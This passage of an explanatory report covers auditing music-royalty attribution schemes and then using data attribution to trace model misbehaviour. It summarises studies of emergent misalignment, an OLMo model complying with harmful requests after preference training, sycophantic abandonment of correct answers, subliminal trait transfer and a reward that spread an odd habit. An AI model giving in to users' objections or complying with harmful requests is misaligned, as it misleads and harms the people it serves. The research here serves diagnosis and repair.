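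An independent auditor can then carry out four checks under a confidentiality agreement:

| Check | What the auditor does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Applies the payout rule to the logged scores and compares revenue with the accounts | Wrong shares or missing revenue |
| Scores | Recalculates scores for a random sample of tracks | A different method or changed settings |
| Training | Repeats random stretches of training from saved checkpoints | Undeclared data or a different procedure |
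| Contribution | Retrains the model without selected catalogs | Scores that don't match real effects |

Running the second check on a sample of tracks keeps the work manageable. If the scores for 1% of tracks are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample should also include extra high-revenue tracks, since a few wrong scores among them could affect most of the money.

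Only the fourth check tests whether the scores measure contribution. An operator could pass the other three with a method that is little better than chance, as long as it applied the method honestly. STIM's listed obligations for licensees don't include saved checkpoints or reruns. Its monthly analyses could help it check the arithmetic, but it would need access to the model to check the scores.

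Planted test works provide some evidence without retraining the model. A collecting society could commission 20 pairs of similar, unreleased pieces and toss a coin to decide which piece in each pair goes into the training set. An auditor then checks which piece the model assigns a higher probability. If training had no effect, the submitted piece would score higher in about 10 pairs, and in 15 or more only about 2% of the time. A high count is good evidence that the operator used the pieces, but a low count proves little because one piece among millions may leave no detectable trace.

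The society could also ask the attribution provider to score all 40 pieces without telling it which ones the operator used. If the unused pieces score as high as the others, the scores don't depend on what the model trained on. This could happen with a gradient-based method as well as with a similarity search, because a gradient can be calculated for any file. Such a method may still be useful, but only together with a reliable list of training works.

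**An appeal route** has to specify who pays for these checks. Suppose the songwriter believes the $60 should have been $80, and retraining without the forty songs costs $20,000. The check would cost far more than the $20 the songwriter could recover. A collecting society could combine many complaints and retrain without a random selection of its members' catalogs. Ordinary royalty contracts often make the company pay for an audit that finds a large enough underpayment, and the same rule could apply here.

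If retraining reveals a bias, owners who didn't complain should also receive the correction. If the results are too noisy to settle a dispute, the contract could use an agreed fallback, as STIM plans to do when attribution is unreliable. A deadline would prevent operators from deleting checkpoints before an appeal is over.

### What proofs of training data can establish

A proof of training data is evidence that a particular model came from a particular dataset and training procedure. One way to provide it is to repeat training from saved checkpoints. An auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared works in the declared order, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

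The auditor can repeat only some of the training, so small changes may go unnoticed. Suppose the operator divides a run into 1,000 stretches and secretly uses undeclared music in ten of them. If the auditor repeats 100 stretches chosen at random, they have about a 35% chance of missing all ten. Repeating 300 reduces this to about 3%. Different processors can also round numbers differently, so the auditor has to allow for small discrepancies, which could hide a small amount of undeclared data.

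The first checkpoint needs a separate check because the operator could start with a model already trained on unlisted music, and every later stretch of training could still match the records. To rule this out, the operator could prove that it generated the starting parameters from a published random seed.

Suno's v6 shows why the definition of training data also matters. Suno says it trained the v6 models from scratch on licensed music and user data, and that the user data consists of preferences. When a customer generates a song, Suno produces two versions and records signals about which one the customer prefers. Some of those preferences may concern songs made by Suno's retired models, whose training data is the subject of several lawsuits. If so, the music used to train the retired models could have influenced v6 slightly and indirectly, and a list of recordings used to train v6 wouldn't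 include it.

Even a perfect proof would establish only what went into the model. That information is needed to check whether the operator had a licence, whether the listed owner really owns a song, and whether an attribution score is accurate, but it doesn't establish any of these.

Public disclosures provide much less. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Kochetkov points out that this summary is the only routine source of information for rights holders, who can't inspect the training data, and that its level of detail suits regulators more than the people who would act on it. The summary doesn't have to list every work, so the songwriter may not be able to tell whether any of the forty songs were in the data. It also doesn't provide the data order, checkpoints or scores needed to check a payment.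 Because the duty applies to general-purpose models, it may not cover a generator that only makes music.

### When a payee owns the measurer

In its launch statement, STIM called for "neutral, third-party" attribution and named Sureel as its preferred provider. Sureel had long argued for independent attribution, according to *華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤* (陳, 2026). It now belongs to Warner, which owns recordings and more than a million music copyrights. Warner says Sureel will remain a standalone platform serving the wider industry, but Warner will still profit if Sureel's scores favour its music.

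In March, three months before the purchase, Kyncl publicly predicted that attribution would replace division by market share and that most of the value would go to "familiar iconic content". He may be right, since customers often ask for music like songs they already know. But Warner owns a lot of this content, so other payees have reason to ask for evidence when Sureel's scores support his prediction.

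The conflict of interest can affect payments even if nobody falsifies a score. Engineers might investigate when a famous Warner song scores surprisingly low but miss the same error in an independent artist's song. If a scheme pays out $1 million a month, raising Warner's share from 20% to 21% would move $10,000 a month away from everyone else, a change the other payees would struggle to detect. Sureel could also learn which independent artists are becoming valuable to AI companies, so it should keep that information from Warner's staff.

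Separate management and a ban on sharing data would help, but they wouldn't show whether the scores are fair. STIM could approve a second attribution provider to score a sample of the same outputs, but disagreement wouldn't prove bias, because unbiased methods often disagree too. A better test would be to apply the retraining check for bias to randomly selected Warner and independent catalogs of similar size. If the scores overstate Warner's contributions more often than the independents', STIM would have grounds to correct the payments or change providers.

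## Auditing which data shaped a model's behaviour

The methods that estimate royalties can also help an auditor find out why a model behaves badly. If a chatbot starts to flatter its users or help with harmful requests, its developer wants to identify the training data that caused this, remove it, and train a better version.

An audit can tolerate errors that would ruin a payment scheme. Suppose 400 of a million training documents cause a harmful behaviour, and 360 of them are among the 10,000 documents with the highest attribution scores. Splitting a royalty equally among those 10,000 documents would send more than 96% of the money to people whose documents did not cause the behaviour. An auditor, however, can remove all 10,000, which are 1% of the data, and retrain the model. If the behaviour disappears, the exact scores don't matter, and the auditor has lost only a little harmless data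 to the errors.

An audit may need to find only a few causes of a model's behaviour, which auditors can confirm by retraining the model a handful of times, whereas a royalty scheme has to calculate every payee's share correctly for each new version of the model. The incentives to cheat also differ, because rights holders want high attribution scores, while somebody who plants harmful data wants low ones.

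However, a payment scheme can always divide its money somehow, whereas an audit may find no data to remove. The behaviour may come from a slight tendency across the whole dataset, an earlier stage of training or the training procedure. Wührl and colleagues point out that commercial services don't disclose their training data, so several of the audits below use the open OLMo models.

### From a complaint to a retraining test

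An audit can follow these steps:

1. Turn the behaviour into a number, such as the percentage of answers to a fixed set of prompts that meet a written definition of flattery.
2. Measure it in saved versions of the model to find the stage of training at which it appeared.
3. Score that stage's training data for influence on the behaviour.
4. Group the high-scoring items by source, such as the website, the supplier or the model that wrote them.
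5. Remove the suspects, or give them less weight, and repeat that stage of training.
6. Repeat it again without an equal amount of data chosen at random, and compare the results over several seeds.

The number chosen in the first step affects the scores in the third. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested several ways of expressing a behaviour as a number and found that the best one depends on the attribution method. TracIn did best with the raw score the model gives to a chosen answer, while LiSSA, another gradient-based method, generally did better with other numbers.

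Skipping the random removal in the last step can make the result misleading. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. The risky advice causes emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. They then used different methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained the model after each removal.

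| How they chose the examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| At random | 50% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.15% |
| Activation changes | 68% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |
| Known source | 100% | 0% |

The probe is a simple classifier that looks for signs of the behaviour in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. The judge is another language model that rates each example. The activation method looks for examples on which fine-tuning changed the activations as it did on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

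Removing examples chosen with EK-FAC reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 6.57 percentage points, only 1.79 points more than the 4.78-point reduction from removing examples at random. The activation method removed slightly fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but reduced the behaviour much more. Unless that difference is due to chance, counting the known bad examples a method finds can't replace retraining the model without the examples it selects.

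Researchers plant the cause in tests like this because real training data has no list of correct answers to compare with, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains. But a planted cause tends to be concentrated and easy to recognise, which makes these tests easier than most real audits.

### A harmful behaviour with a removable cause

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model. OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after its first round of fine-tuning, but after preference training it complied with them if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, and makes the model favour answers like the accepted one.

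Goodfire's researchers represented the behaviour as a direction in the model's activations. To find it, they subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusal from those for the later model's harmful answer, and averaged the difference over 150 prompts. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one. They scored the pair by the cosine similarity between this difference and the behaviour's direction.

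In the five top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected answer refused it. Removing the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers to 120 new prompts by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced them by 78%, with a small loss of mathematical ability. With 30,000 pairs, the probe did better than a gradient-based method and a language-model judge, but both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Scoring all the data cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient-based method and $500 with the judge.

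Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset. Leaving out the four that contributed most to the behaviour reduced harmful answers by 84%, the largest effect of all. The two approaches can't be compared fairly, because four of twenty models would account for at least 20% of the pairs if they all wrote equal amounts, while 30,000 pairs are only 8%. The developer could still act on the result by no longer using those four models.

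The developer can act on these results without knowing which of the 30,000 pairs mattered. If the pairs had owners who were owed royalties, the experiment would give no basis for paying one more than another.

### Causes that no single document reveals

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) investigated sycophantic agreement, a behaviour whose cause was much harder to see. A model shows this behaviour when it gives a correct answer and then abandons it because the user objects. The researchers chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and challenged the answers in 11 ways. OLMo-3-7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

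Nothing in the preference data looked like this behaviour. Users corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 examples, and in those the user was usually asking for an update that the model had missed. Using a probe like Goodfire's to remove up to 60,000 examples had little effect on the sycophancy.

The researchers traced the cause to which models had written the answers. In almost half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the accepted answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The large model's sycophancy rate was about 22 times the small one's. Preference training teaches a model the difference between the accepted and rejected answers, and here that difference evidently included a slight tendency to give in, even though no single answer displayed it. OLMo gave in 35% of the time after training on these pairs alone, and 0.6% of the time when the researchers reversed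 the labels so that the small model's answers were the accepted ones.

They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates predicted the trained model's rate well, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

In a related effect called subliminal learning, behavioural traits transfer through training data that appears unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues showed that this can happen, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Similarity search can't detect it. An auditor who searched OLMo's preference data for conversations in which an assistant gives in would miss all the pairs responsible for that behaviour, because they resemble it no more than any other pair does.

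The auditor can still find the source by retraining without one supplier or teacher model at a time, but only if the developer recorded where each item came from. Lee and colleagues found that patterns for whole families of data recur between runs but rankings of single items don't, which also favours testing data in groups.

Sometimes removing even whole groups of training examples makes little difference to a model's behaviour. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including heavy use of bold type, presenting both sides of every issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the top 10% or 25% of examples according to several attribution methods. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are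 valid", yet the model used such phrases just as often after the top 10% were removed. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers that used bold type.

Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Removing high-scoring examples reduced refusals, and a model fine-tuned only on coding problems didn't refuse any more often than before. When the researchers added the top 25% of refusal examples to the coding data, refusals returned. Adding data back is a useful second test because it shows that those examples can produce the behaviour, not only that the behaviour depends on them.

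The other behaviours all appeared to some degree after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned in an earlier training stage to act like a typical chatbot, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings this out. If so, an auditor who examines only the fine-tuning data will not find the cause. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version that had skipped that stage, which fits their explanation. But they trained on just 1% of the available data and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so filtering may work differently in full training.

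### Tracing a habit to a reward or a data error

Developers can sometimes trace a model's behaviour to their own training without attribution scores. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

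OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model generates answers and a reward signal scores them. It compared answers to the same problem with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward designed for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned them. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers generated without the Nerdy instructions, so the habit had spread beyond that personality.

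Some goblin-filled answers ended up in the data for later fine-tuning, where they could reinforce the habit. An attribution method might well have ranked these answers highly, perhaps correctly. But removing them would have left in place the reward that produced them, so OpenAI removed the reward as well. It didn't report retraining the same model without the reward, so we don't know how much of the habit the reward caused.

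Anthropic traced a different problem to training data by examining a model's activations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages entirely in English. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that the activations represented the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, this led researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. A search for texts similar to the Russian reply would have found plenty of ordinary Russian, but the fault was in how the data paired prompts with answers.

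Text search can work well when a behaviour includes a distinctive term. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes cited instructions from Jones Foods, a company invented for a scenario in a research paper. Anthropic believes the model learned this from transcripts released with the paper. Searching the training data for the company's name would be a sensible way to start an audit of this behaviour, although only retraining without the transcripts could confirm the cause.

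### When a model generates its own training data

Influence methods usually assume that removing one item leaves the rest of the training data unchanged. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption because the model learns from its own attempts. Removing an early attempt from training would change the model's later attempts.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two questions an auditor might have in mind: how the model would differ without an attempt's effect if all the later attempts stayed the same (replay), and how it would differ if the changed model generated new later attempts (intervention).

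Suppose an early attempt lowers the final model's test score by 1 point if the later data stays the same. It also raises the model's chance of trying a certain strategy from 20% to 60%, and trying that strategy adds 10 points to the final score. Replay gives the attempt an effect of −1, but the full effect is −1 + 0.4 × 10 = +3. An auditor who relied on replay would remove the attempt, expecting the model to improve, and make it worse.

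Rege proves that such reversals can occur even in a learner that makes just two choices between two options. Better replay methods can't solve the problem in general, because working out the full effect requires knowing both how the model would respond to every possible sequence of later data and how the change would affect which data the model collects.

There are two exceptions. When the learning rate is small and the model keeps trying all its options, the gap between replay and intervention is at most proportional to the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts this limit to a quarter. An auditor can also calculate the full effect from logs if the model influences later data only through its own choices and the auditor knows the probabilities of those choices. Training on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed scoring rule might meet these conditions, but training that selects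 harder prompts as the model improves would not, unless the auditor also knew exactly how the selection worked.

Attribution scores can mislead an audit even when the cause of the behaviour is known. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a small language model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". A few fine-tuning examples introduced the link, and extra rewards for some early attempts then reinforced it. Gradient-based methods seemed to identify the responsible training steps, succeeding more than four times as often as chance. But ranking steps by the size of their gradients, with no information about the behaviour, worked about as well.

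This happened because, under this training method, the model learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same prompt. The extra rewards created such differences, so the affected steps had larger gradients. The scores therefore identified steps where the model learned something, not the attempts that taught it this behaviour.

Nautiyal also tested whether the scores could distinguish attempts with the behaviour from those without it. After a correction for each text's fluency under the model, the leading method ranked the attempt with the behaviour higher in 49%, 62% and 63% of pairs on three seeds, where 50% is chance. When the second model generated new attempts, its result fell from 62% to 53%.

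Retraining gave a much clearer answer. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the attempts with extra rewards reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds, while removing the same number of other attempts changed nothing. But Nautiyal knew which attempts to remove, and a real auditor wouldn't. It may be more practical to switch off one reward or one set of tasks at a time and let the model generate new attempts. This also measures the full effect, which replay misses. The auditor would need several seeds, because the planted behaviour in the main experiment appeared on between 40% and 100% of test prompts under identical settings.

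### What a top-ranked document doesn't prove

An explanation based only on the top few documents can be misleading, as Vetter and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment illustrates. They identified activation patterns in four open models that could make the models behave harmfully when amplified, then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one triggered these patterns. The top documents contained recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power, which seem to offer a convincing explanation.

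But fine-tuning models on those documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The wording or the question-and-answer format therefore mattered as well as the subject. The experiment doesn't rule out the documents as a cause, because including them in a model's original training may have a different effect from fine-tuning on them later. The models' developers also hadn't disclosed the original training data, so the researchers had to use a public collection in its place.

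Some documents rank highly for trivial reasons. In a comparison reported in *Concept Influence* (2026), ordinary influence functions often highlighted groups of documents about law or tax only because those terms appeared in the prompt. The paper proposes scoring data by its effect on a concept, such as evil, instead of on one particular answer. Scoring many different prompts for the same behaviour would be another way to reduce these irrelevant matches.

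Even a good ranking may be more informative about how a model generalises than about which document to blame. Anthropic brought influence functions to large language models in 2023 to study generalisation. It explains that if a model answers by splicing together pieces of its training data, the most influential texts should express nearly the same thoughts as the answer. If they share only an abstract theme with it, the model has probably learned a more general concept. In that case, it could have learned the same thing from many other documents, and removing the top-ranked one may change nothing.

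An auditor should therefore treat a top-ranked document as only a possible cause of the behaviour until a removal test supports the link. Even then, the result applies to the removed documents as a group, not necessarily to each one. It also doesn't show that an author did anything wrong. For example, a model might pick up a villain's manner from a novel because the developer chose to train on the book.
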